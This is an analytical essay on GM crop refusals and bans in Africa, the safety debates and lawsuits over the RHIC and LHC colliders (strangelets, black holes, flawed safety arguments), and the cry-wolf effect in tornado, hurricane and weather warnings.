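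Zambia's refusal is much harder to defend on commercial grounds. In 2003 only 4 percent of its $5 million in "possibly GM" exports, about $200,000, went to Europe, and milling the maize would have protected even that. The refusal made sense only if the maize was dangerous to eat. Americans had been eating GM food for six years when Zambia refused it, and in 2001 the European Union had published a summary of 81 studies that found no added harm from approved GM crops. Turning down food during a famine because of such a weak suspicion was overcautious. How much harm it did depends on how quickly donors replaced the American maize with other grain.

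### Treaties, laws and campaigners

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a United Nations treaty adopted in 2000, governs trade in living GM organisms. For grain that people will eat or process, it requires only that the exporter warn that a shipment may contain GM organisms and state that it is not for planting. Governments may set stricter rules, such as requiring milling or banning the grain completely, but the treaty does not require them to.

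Many African governments nevertheless concluded that they had to pass a biosafety law before they could approve any GM crop. Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, point out that the treaty makes exceptions for countries without such a law, and argue that politicians often use the drafting of one to delay. Uganda refused field trials of Bt cotton and maize after scientists applied in 2000, partly because it had no biosafety policy. It has since approved more than 17 field experiments, but according to Ipinyomi and colleagues, its farmers still can't plant GM crops commercially because it has no biosafety law.

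Foreign campaigners have also played a part. Ipinyomi and colleagues cite research that links some African refusals of GM maize to environmental groups in Europe and North America. In 2025 Greenpeace Africa held a joint press conference with two Kenyan organisations to celebrate a court order against GM imports. This shows that Greenpeace supported the Kenyan campaign, but not that it started or funded it. Foreign money has supported GM crops too. The American aid agency USAID tried to develop GM potatoes in Egypt and helped to develop an insect-resistant cowpea for Nigeria.

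### African reasons for saying no

Many African objections have little to do with Europe. One is that companies developed the first GM crops for people elsewhere. Paarlberg accepts this, noting that few African farmers grew soybeans, while companies neglected cassava, sorghum and cowpeas. According to Ipinyomi and colleagues, companies expected little revenue from poor farmers who save their own seed. Lifting a ban in 2005 would have changed almost nothing for a family that lived on cassava.

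Another objection is that GM seed addresses the wrong problem. Kenyan farmers can already buy high-yielding hybrid maize, but their harvests remain low because soils are poor and many farmers can't afford enough fertiliser. *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* (Leny, 2026) reports critics' fear that GM crops will draw attention away from soil and from advice to farmers. This is a good argument about how to spend public money but a weaker one for a ban, since farmers who see no benefit in the seed don't have to buy it.

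Control of seed matters to people across the region. In November 2025 a Kenyan court struck down rules that restricted farmers from saving and sharing indigenous seeds, though the case was not about GM crops. Tanzanian officials reject GM crops in the name of food sovereignty and say the country already grows more food than it needs, according to the Daily News' *GMO rift widens*. Some Nigerian opponents suspect an American plan to take over the country's seed supply. Such suspicions may be exaggerated, but they did not come from European fears about food safety.

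### What a year's delay might cost

Wesseler and colleagues made the best-known estimate of what Africans lose by waiting for GM crops. They studied insect-resistant maize in Kenya, disease-resistant cooking bananas in Uganda, and cowpea in Benin, Niger and Nigeria. Cowpea is a protein-rich bean that caterpillars called pod borers often ruin. The GM version carries a Bt gene that kills them.

Their model first estimates the economic gain. Better harvests lower the price that shoppers pay and, in most cases, raise farmers' incomes. Farmers take up the seed slowly at first, then faster, until it reaches a ceiling of 40 percent after 20 years. For Nigerian cowpea, the whole stream of gains is worth about $710 million today. A one-year delay pushes everything back by a year, and at the model's discount rate of 4 percent that makes it worth about 3.9 percent less:

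$710 million × 0.039 ≈ $28 million

The model then adds the benefit of better nutrition, which it measures by stunting. A child counts as stunted if he or she is far below the normal height for his or her age. The calculation for Nigeria runs as follows:

- About 5.9 million rural children were stunted, at an assumed cost of $1,000 each in lost productivity, or $5.9 billion.
- The extra cowpea would supply about 5,220 calories per person per year, roughly 14 a day, or 1 percent of needs.
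- If stunting also falls by 1 percent, the gain is about $61 million a year once everyone benefits.
- A different method, based on research by Smith and Haddad, gives only $17 million.

Both figures shrink once the model allows for slow adoption. The cost of a one-year delay, in millions of dollars, is then:

| | Stunting falls in step with calories | Smith and Haddad's method |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' loss | 18.7 | 18.7 |
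| Farmers' loss | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Cost of extra stunting | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Total | 46.6 | 33.1 |

This is the source of the published range of $33 million to $46 million. Wesseler and colleagues also estimate that the delay would cause between 100 and 3,000 deaths, a thirtyfold range. The dollar figures all assume the same rate of adoption, while the estimates of deaths also cover adoption ceilings of 80 and 100 percent and a faster spread of the seed. The two ways of measuring malnutrition differ by a factor of 3.6, and raising the ceiling from 40 to 100 percent could multiply the effect by 2.5. If deaths rise in proportion, these two factors together would explain a ninefold difference, and faster adoption explains some of the rest.

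Even the lower estimates depend on debatable assumptions. The model assumes Nigerians would eat 25 percent more cowpea, although it puts the yield gain at 12.5 percent. If they ate only 12.5 percent more, the nutritional benefit would halve. But the model counts only calories and not cowpea's protein, so it could also underestimate the benefit.

All these numbers are forecasts. Zambrano, Wood-Sichra and colleagues (2022) worked with Nigerian economists on *Opportunities for Orphan Crops*, which put the total value of the same cowpea at $336 million, less than half the earlier figure. Its estimates ranged from $10 million to $1,081 million, depending on how much yields rose, how many farmers planted the cowpea and how their costs changed. The Gates Foundation and USAID, which both support GM crops for Africa, helped fund the study.

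### Whose delay was it?

Blaming European critics for any of these losses requires knowing how much of the delay they caused, which is difficult to determine for the Ugandan banana. Wesseler and colleagues estimate that introducing a banana resistant to a leaf disease in 2007 could have saved between 500 and 5,500 lives in Uganda over a decade. But field trials of that banana began only in 2007, so it was not ready for farmers then, whatever the regulators did. When Wesseler and colleagues contacted experts ten years later, they could not establish what had become of it. Their estimate for Kenyan maize, 440 to 4,000 lives, has a firmer basis because the scientists developing the maize had planned to get it to farmers by 2006.

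Nigeria's cowpea was also late. Wesseler and colleagues expected it in 2017, and farmers first planted it in June 2021. By their model, a four-year delay cost roughly $125 million to $175 million. But the last year and a half of the delay came after Nigeria registered the variety in December 2019, and was spent demonstrating it and multiplying the seed. Zambrano and colleagues also treat slow research, slow regulators and a shortage of seed as possible causes of delay. They calculate that a five-year delay would reduce the value of the GM crops they studied by 23 to 38 percent.

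Wesseler and colleagues offer one reason why critics can easily slow a decision. Their model allows for irreversible harm, so waiting for information has some value. A delay is worthwhile once the feared cost reaches about 68 percent of the expected benefit, so an opponent who raises a new doubt shortly before a decision does not have to show that the crop would do more harm than good. The same calculation gives governments a defence, since some waiting is rational if it produces information.

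### Where farmers planted GM crops

South Africa has the longest record with GM crops. It approved Bt cotton in 1997 and GM maize soon afterwards, and by 2020 GM varieties made up 82 percent of its maize area, or 2.1 million hectares. Paarlberg reports that in the early years GM maize raised farmers' net income by an average of $27 a hectare on unirrigated land. Ipinyomi and colleagues describe higher yields, less insecticide use and no documented harm to health in more than two decades. But insects evolved resistance to the first Bt maize, and a new version replaced it in 2010. South Africa may also be a poor guide to the rest of the continent, because large farms grow about three-quarters of the country's food.

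Nigeria's GM cowpea is a better test of whether GM crops can help smallholders. Early evidence came from farmers' own reports of larger harvests and less spraying. Ipinyomi and colleagues now estimate that it raises yields by about 20 percent, more than the 12.5 percent in the 2017 model. But the model also assumed that the seed would eventually cover 40 percent of the crop. Nigeria is still far from that, with a total GM area of 10,000 hectares according to the same review.

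Burkina Faso abandoned GM cotton because of poor fibre quality, not safety concerns. By 2015 it was Africa's largest grower of Bt cotton, which needed about a sixth of the usual pesticide. Farmers liked the yields and the extra income. But after Monsanto put the Bt trait into local varieties, the fibres became shorter and the harvested cotton contained less usable fibre. Burkina Faso had been known for its long, strong fibres, so its cotton sold for less. The cotton companies, which supply the seed and buy the whole crop, decided to phase out the GM varieties by the 2017–18 season.

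It is hard to blame European consumers for that, since even the most sensitive European buyers accepted fibre from GM cotton. Breeders struggled to explain why the cotton's quality had fallen, and the people who had to sell it decided to drop the crop. Sudan, by contrast, expanded its Bt cotton from 20,000 hectares in 2012 to 240,000 in 2018, about 95 percent of its cotton land. It used Chinese and Indian seed, so it did not have to depend on Western companies to grow GM crops.

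### Kenya's ban, 2012 to 2026

Kenya had a biosafety law, a regulator and detailed rules by 2012. Its cabinet overrode them on 8 November that year, banning GM imports and open cultivation until experts had reviewed the health effects. The decision came two months after Séralini's rat study was published, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the study influenced it. The ban lasted a decade, continuing long after the journal had retracted the study.

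A government task force completed its review in 2014, but the government never published the report, as Kenya's Court of Appeal recounts in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025). On 3 October 2022, during a severe drought, President William Ruto's cabinet cited the task force's recommendation when it lifted the ban and authorised GM white maize. At least four lawsuits followed, and the plaintiffs included a lawyer, the Law Society of Kenya and the Kenya Peasants League.

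The courts then took the country back and forth:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | The High Court suspends the lifting of the ban, citing the precautionary principle |
| October 2023 | The Environment and Land Court rejects the Law Society's case |
| November 2024 | The High Court dismisses the other cases because the issue has already been decided |
| March 2025 | The Court of Appeal blocks further steps towards GM imports until it hears an appeal |

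Only the 2023 judgment addressed the evidence of harm. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reports that the court found too little evidence of a threat to health or the environment and was satisfied with Kenya's system for checking GM crops. The 2025 order did not overturn that finding. The appeal concerned a procedural question, whether the High Court was right to treat the remaining cases as already decided.

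The appeal judges again relied on the precautionary principle. They reasoned that farmers would save and spread GM seed, that GM maize would cross with other varieties, and that both would be hard to undo. This is a sensible reason for caution about planting, but it applies much less to milled maize, which can't grow. The court stopped both instead of allowing only milled maize, as several of Kenya's neighbours to the south had done as a compromise in 2002.

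Some work on modified crops has continued despite the order. Bt cotton remains approved for planting, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In May 2026 the regulator decided that gene-edited bananas resistant to a bacterial disease were not GM organisms, because they contained no foreign genes. CGIAR's *Kenya Clears Path for Field Trials of Gene-Edited Banana* (2026) reports that the decision opened the way for field trials.

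The judges had expected the appeal to take "a couple of months" and thought that well worth the wait. It was apparently still undecided in late 2026, after another drought had ruined the maize crop. Kenya needed to import about two million tonnes, half its annual consumption. In *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports*, Sihlobo (2026) urged the government to buy from South Africa. He is chief economist of the South African Agricultural Business Chamber, which represents an industry that would profit, but the shortage was real. South Africa had harvested a record 17.4 million tonnes and needed only 12 million, according to allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026).

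Kenyans eat white maize, which few countries grow in large amounts. Mexico and Zambia also produce it, so Kenya can still import maize under the restriction. But Kenyans have to pay any extra that this maize costs, and families who can't afford it are harmed.

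## Claims that particle colliders could destroy the Earth

Critics of particle colliders have gone to court over the claim that the machines could destroy the Earth. A collider accelerates two beams of particles to almost the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study the debris. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It mostly collides protons, in a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres long.

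In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) traces the alarm to a letter that *Scientific American* published in July 1999, in which a reader, Walter Wagner, worried that RHIC might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make objects called strangelets. He added that a strangelet disaster was not plausible. Newspapers took up the story anyway, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

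### How a strangelet would grow

The nuclei of ordinary atoms contain two kinds of quark, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays almost at once. Some theorists have suggested that matter with roughly equal numbers of all three might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A small lump of this matter is called a strangelet.

Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, explained how a strangelet could become dangerous. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. The larger lump would then be positive, but it could capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb another nucleus. The reviewers knew of no absolute barrier to this growth. A positively charged strangelet would do no harm on Earth, because it would repel nuclei.

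RHIC could start such a process only if strange matter was stable, if tiny lumps of it, called strangelets, lasted long enough to come to rest, if the most stable strangelets were negatively charged, and if a collision could make one. The reviewers thought each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace.

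In a revised version they put a number on it. Each particle added to a growing clump makes the clump about 50 times rarer, and each strange quark makes it another five times rarer. A dangerous strangelet might be as heavy as 20 protons and neutrons and contain 22 strange quarks. Almost every collision makes a clump of two, so it would need 18 more particles:

0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision

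RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, so the chance of making even one such strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

### The cosmic-ray argument and its gap

Theory can be wrong, so the reviewers also looked at collisions in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei such as iron. Over the Moon's five billion years, these iron nuclei have struck iron in its surface about 10²⁸ times. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

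The Moon's survival under cosmic-ray bombardment does not by itself rule out danger from a collider. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products shoot forward, and a strangelet among them might break up before it stopped. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so a strangelet could come to rest intact.

Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, working at CERN, addressed this problem in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, sometimes nearly head-on. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside newly forming stars and blow them apart in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. The three physicists calculated from that rate that the chance of a rapid disaster was below 1 in 50 million over RHIC's ten years of operation.

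In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000) then tested the evidence from nature against pessimistic assumptions. If only collisions between two gold nuclei could make strangelets, the Moon's survival would not be evidence of safety, because such collisions are too rare there. A strangelet that lasted a year could destroy the Earth, but in space it would decay long before it joined a star. Kent argued that the evidence from nature therefore also relied on theory. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous, and he did not challenge the theoretical arguments.

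### "A comfortable margin of error"

The bounds from the Moon depended on which natural collisions were a fair match for RHIC's. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied such bounds by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the number of deaths to expect if the risk were as high as the bound allowed:

| Evidence | First version | Revised version | Expected deaths at the later figure |
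|---|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, lower energies | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon: heavy nuclei hitting iron, lower energies | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, RHIC's energies | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Supernovae (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz) | 1 in 50 million | unchanged | 120 |

In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that even the bounds of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent's own paper originally gave the weakest bound as 1 in 5,000, and in 2015 he explained that he had doubled it by accident.

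He also guessed how four good physicists could have called such a bound comfortable. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them all would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, only one dangerous strangelet should have formed there, and the Moon's chance of survival would be e⁻¹, or 37 percent. Its survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but not a risk of 1 in 10,000.

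Dar, De Rújula and Heinz made a similar slip when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, each with a risk of up to 1 in 50 million of destroying the Earth. If the risk were at that upper limit, the chance of destruction over the whole run would be 63 percent.

These numbers, including the figure of 60,000 deaths, are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Someone who has spent 100 days in a town without seeing rain can be fairly confident that it rains there on fewer than 3 percent of days, but it may never rain there at all. Kent wrote that the risk from colliders is exactly zero if current theory is right.

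Even so, an upper bound on the risk is reassuring on its own only if a risk that high would be acceptable. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. That figure comes from multiplying the probability by the world's population, which is an ordinary way of comparing risks, though De Rújula called it "absurd". British rules for nuclear waste did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. By analogy, Kent calculated that the risk of killing everyone should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

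That standard leaves out the benefits of the experiment, as Kent partly conceded. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which any artificial risk would be acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that a natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. The weakest of the revised bounds is one in a million a year, which is a thousand times too high to pass the asteroid test.

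Kent was right that the bounds alone were not good enough. The case for RHIC rested on the theoretical arguments, which gave a far smaller probability of disaster, and on how much anyone should trust them.

### Black holes at CERN

The history of the black-hole question gives some reason to distrust safety assessments. In 1999 Busza and colleagues calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions would be too weak to make a black hole by a factor of about 10²². They called a collider that could come close to making one a "pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that gravity could be much stronger at tiny distances if space has extra, hidden dimensions. In that case, the LHC, which was already under construction, might make a black hole every second.

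CERN's next safety review, in 2003, relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes lose energy as radiation. If he was right, any black hole the LHC made would be so small that it would evaporate almost instantly. But nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, known for work supporting the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes emit it. Unruh later said that critics of the LHC had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

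A stable black hole would swallow the Earth gradually, because it would be far smaller than an atom and would pass through solid rock, growing only when it ran directly into a particle. Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, calculated that the Earth might be destroyed a little over five years after the LHC reached full energy. In 2008, Steven Giddings, who had helped to predict the black holes, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN made a more detailed calculation and found that the time depends on the number of dimensions. With seven dimensions, including time, it would take at least six billion years, by which point the Sun will probably have engulfed the Earth. With five, it could take as little as 300,000 years.

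They also had to deal with the old gap in the cosmic-ray argument, because a fast black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly straight through the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe their answer as three arguments, each of which matters only if the one before it fails:

- Several physical theories predict that the black holes would evaporate.
- If they did not, those with an electric charge would interact strongly with matter, and the ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth. A black hole could escape this test only by losing its charge quickly, which current physics suggests a non-evaporating one could not do.
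- If they were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would catch them. Any black hole that could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth would destroy such a star much faster still.

White dwarfs and neutron stars are the densest stars known. Neutron stars stop black holes best, but their magnetic fields can slow the incoming cosmic rays until the collisions are weaker than the LHC's. White dwarfs are less dense, and many have strong fields too. Giddings and Mangano found eight white dwarfs with the right mass, magnetic field and age. All eight still exist, so either cosmic rays do not make dangerous black holes or some part of the calculation is wrong.

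Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, argued that very small black holes might pass through even a white dwarf. According to Johnson, Giddings and Mangano quickly answered another of Plaga's arguments but had not replied to this one by late 2009. Plaga wanted CERN to raise the energy in steps, though he did not predict a disaster. CERN ended up doing so for a different reason, after a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units in September 2008. The LHC ran at no more than about 60 percent of its design energy until 2015.

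Officials also overstated the result. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group restated this as "no conceivable danger", and its Scientific Policy Committee then described the group's report as "proof".

### What if the argument for safety is wrong?

Mangano said in a talk that if dangerous black holes were possible, the chance of even one suitable white dwarf surviving was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues explain that nobody should take such a tiny number at face value, because it is the probability of an event if the argument behind it is sound, and the chance of a mistake in the argument may be much larger.

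Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is not (¬A), so the probability of catastrophe has two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying that rule to each part gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

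Here P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only that one number. Suppose it is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

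A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3 percent chance of error overall. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

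RHIC's safety case had a flaw as well. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if collisions in nature destroyed most planets, anyone considering the question would be living on one that had survived.

Ord and colleagues answer several objections to their formula. More uncertainty could in principle lower a probability as easily as raise it, but a probability already close to zero can hardly fall. Some doubt will always remain, but independent arguments can reduce it, as Giddings and Mangano's three layers did. The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. If there is a 90 percent chance that the paper is wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the weighted average of the two estimates is still about one in ten million.

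A more serious objection is that it could justify endless fear. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with disaster, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding on to it. But this reply depends on what counts as plausible. An imaginative critic can invent a mechanism for almost any new experiment, demand a safety argument, and then point out that the argument might contain a mistake. With the whole Earth at stake, even a very small remaining doubt seems enough to rule out the experiment.

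The formula's result is also only as reliable as the estimate of its least understood term, P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. The one in a million in the example is the product of two numbers that Ord and colleagues chose for illustration. If P(X|¬A) were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw would add only 10⁻¹² to the estimated risk, barely changing the report's figure.

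There is good reason to think that the chance of a collider disaster is small even if a safety argument is flawed, because flawed arguments often have true conclusions. After Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the flaw they had found, their bound on the risk was below 10⁻¹² a year, stricter than the 2 × 10⁻⁹ that Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had calculated. Even if the supernova argument failed completely, a strangelet disaster would still require all the unlikely physics that the Brookhaven reviewers described.

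Ord and colleagues were more cautious. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that its safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. For the risk to be acceptable, the probability of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought it bold to assume this without a substantive argument. They asked for more analysis by people both inside and outside physics. That was reasonable in 2008, since a review costs very little compared with a collider.

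### The courts never judged the physics

Wagner had already sued over RHIC without success. In March 2008 he and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the LHC until American agencies had studied its safety. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, the law applied in the Calvert Cliffs ruling on nuclear power.

The judge dismissed the case that September. The United States had contributed $531 million to a machine that, according to an affidavit, cost $5.84 billion, and the country had no vote on CERN's council. She ruled that American involvement was not a "major federal action", so the law did not apply and her court had no jurisdiction.

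In August 2010 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff has to show a credible threat of harm, and the judges found only a speculative fear. They added that the US government did not control CERN, so the government's failure to write an environmental report could not cause the destruction Wagner feared. Neither court decided whether the LHC was dangerous, although calling the fear speculative came close to a judgment on the science.

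Critics also failed in Europe, where CERN has legal immunity in its host countries, Switzerland and France. In August 2008 a group that included Rössler asked the European Court of Human Rights to block the collider's start-up, arguing that it threatened the right to life. The court refused to issue an emergency order.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court engaged more with the argument when, in February 2010, it rejected a complaint from a German woman who wanted her government to intervene at CERN. The judges held that even when the feared harm is the end of the world, a complainant must explain how the experiment could conceivably cause it, and that a general distrust of the laws of physics is not enough. Otherwise, they reasoned, anyone could block any research project by inventing a suitable warning. This is a sensible limit, although it would not have excluded a careful critic like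 Plaga, who described a mechanism.

### Johnson's proposal for judges

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) argues that courts can and should judge such cases. He accepts that judges can't check the physics and that nearly every expert has a stake in the experiment. CERN has boasted that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research, and all five members of its 2008 safety group came from its own theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". CERN also told its officials to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small.

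Johnson would therefore have judges ask who gains if the experiment goes ahead, how the laboratory treats dissent, and whether the safety argument is simple or depends on many judgement calls. Judges would also compare what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about risk elsewhere. For example, Lisa Randall, a physicist who considers the LHC safe, has written that in finance even unlikely events need attention if they could do enough damage, and that experts have conflicts of interest.

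These questions help in deciding how far to trust an assurance, but they are a poor guide to whether it is true. CERN does badly on almost all of them, yet its conclusion has held up. The simplicity of an argument is an especially unreliable sign that it is right. The physicist Francesco Calogero accused colleagues of caring too much about public relations, but he accepted the 1999 calculation on black holes because it was "simple, hence quite reliable". That calculation did not account for extra dimensions, and the complicated argument about white dwarfs is still the best evidence against stable black holes. The comparison with finance also has a weakness, because bankers had no evidence equivalent to billions of years of cosmic rays.

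A judge could use Johnson's questions more narrowly, to decide whether to order an independent review before a collider starts. A review would have been a small burden on CERN, whereas a permanent injunction would have prevented the LHC from discovering the Higgs boson in 2012.

### What years of safe running add

Shortly before the LHC started, Ellis told colleagues that the best answer to the critics was to switch it on, and that within weeks everyone would know his safety group was right. But by Giddings and Mangano's own figures, a stable black hole could remain unnoticed inside the Earth for hundreds of thousands of years.

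A collider's safety record is weak evidence even against a quick disaster. If a collider had an 11 percent chance of destroying the Earth each year, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 25 years. Twenty-five safe years therefore rule out only a yearly risk much above one in ten, whereas even the weakest of the revised Moon bounds was one in a million. Tegmark and Bostrom's point that nobody would be left to record a failure weakens the evidence further.

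The LHC's detectors have looked for signs of black holes and extra dimensions and found none, which makes it less likely that the collider can produce black holes at all. Rössler's five years have also passed, counting from 2015, when the collider came close to its design energy.

Wagner and Rössler were almost certainly wrong about the danger. The main evidence against them comes from the Moon and the stars and predates both colliders. The safety reviewers were right that the colliders were safe, but they overstated how much some of their arguments proved. Kent found these mistakes without claiming that a disaster was likely, so RHIC's safe operation doesn't refute him.

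No government stopped either collider, so the alarm did not lead to mistaken regulation. Responding to it took some legal fees and several physicists' time, and left CERN with a better safety argument than it had before.

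## Whether false alarms cost critics their credibility

Outside critics have influence only if people believe them. The fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests that a false alarm uses up some of that belief, and that people may then ignore a later warning that is true. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. It has three steps:

- A warning fails, and people notice.
- They trust the source less.
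- They do less about its next warning.

A false alarm does not always lead people to ignore later warnings from the same source. They may never learn that the alarm was false, they may excuse the source, or they may trust it less and still act because acting takes little effort.

Suppose a listener thinks a new source is equally likely to be careful, with half its warnings true, or careless, with one in ten true. A careful source's warning is false with probability 0.5, and a careless source's with probability 0.9. After one false alarm, the chance that the source is careful falls from 50 percent to:

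(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 36 percent

| False alarms so far | Chance the source is careful | Chance the next warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% |

If this listener acts only on warnings with at least a 20 percent chance of being true, he will ignore the source after the second false alarm. With a threshold of 5 percent, his trust would fall just as far, but he would never ignore the source, because even a careless source is right one time in ten.

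### Electric shocks, tornadoes and road salt

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz produced the false-alarm effect in laboratory experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers that they would soon receive a painful electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. But the volunteers had no way to protect themselves, so the experiments did not show whether a false alarm makes people less likely to take protective action.

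Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Forecasters count a warning as a false alarm if no tornado follows. Roughly three in four warnings are false alarms, though the ratio varies from place to place. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the local false-alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries when a tornado struck.

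That is a large effect, but the analysis did not measure trust or behaviour. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed people about both. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but respondents' impressions of how often local warnings were false alarms did not match the actual rate. If residents don't know that their warnings are unusually unreliable, loss of trust is a less convincing explanation for their behaviour, and something else about those counties may be responsible.

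LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. They saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a computer. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants whose computer raised many false alarms followed its advice less often and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate among the 354 participants, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference.

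Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more, because a forecaster who says only "salt the roads" looks wrong whenever the night stays warm. Forecasting a 30 percent chance of ice lets people know in advance that the roads will probably be fine.

### Why evacuation orders held up

Officials ordered people to leave the South Carolina coast before Hurricane Bertha in July 1996 and again before Hurricane Fran that September. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter (1998) found that the first order had little effect on how residents responded to the second. However, Fran was stronger, which could have hidden a small loss of trust.

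Hurricane warnings probably kept their credibility better than tornado warnings because there were fewer false alarms. South Carolinians had just had one, while people in tornado country live with many. A hurricane that wrecks the neighbouring state also looks like a lucky escape, while a tornado that never forms leaves nothing to see. How much a warning disrupts people's lives can't explain the difference, because leaving home for several days is far harder on a family than spending half an hour in a basement, which should have led people to ignore hurricane warnings sooner.

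Hurricanes also give people days to check the forecast for themselves. In laboratory work on alarm systems, most people ignored many alarms when no more than half were genuine, but they ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was real. Checking is dangerous when time is short. In Carnation, Washington, a dam's siren has gone off by mistake so often that one resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she suspected waiting was the wrong decision.

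### How campaigners differ from forecasters

The long wait to learn whether a warning was right protects critics from the cry-wolf effect, deservedly or not. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within an hour or so, but a campaigner's warning can take decades to settle, and by then many people have forgotten who raised it. A correction may also fail to reach those who acted on the warning. Kenya's ban on GM food, for example, outlasted the retraction of Séralini's rat study by almost nine years.

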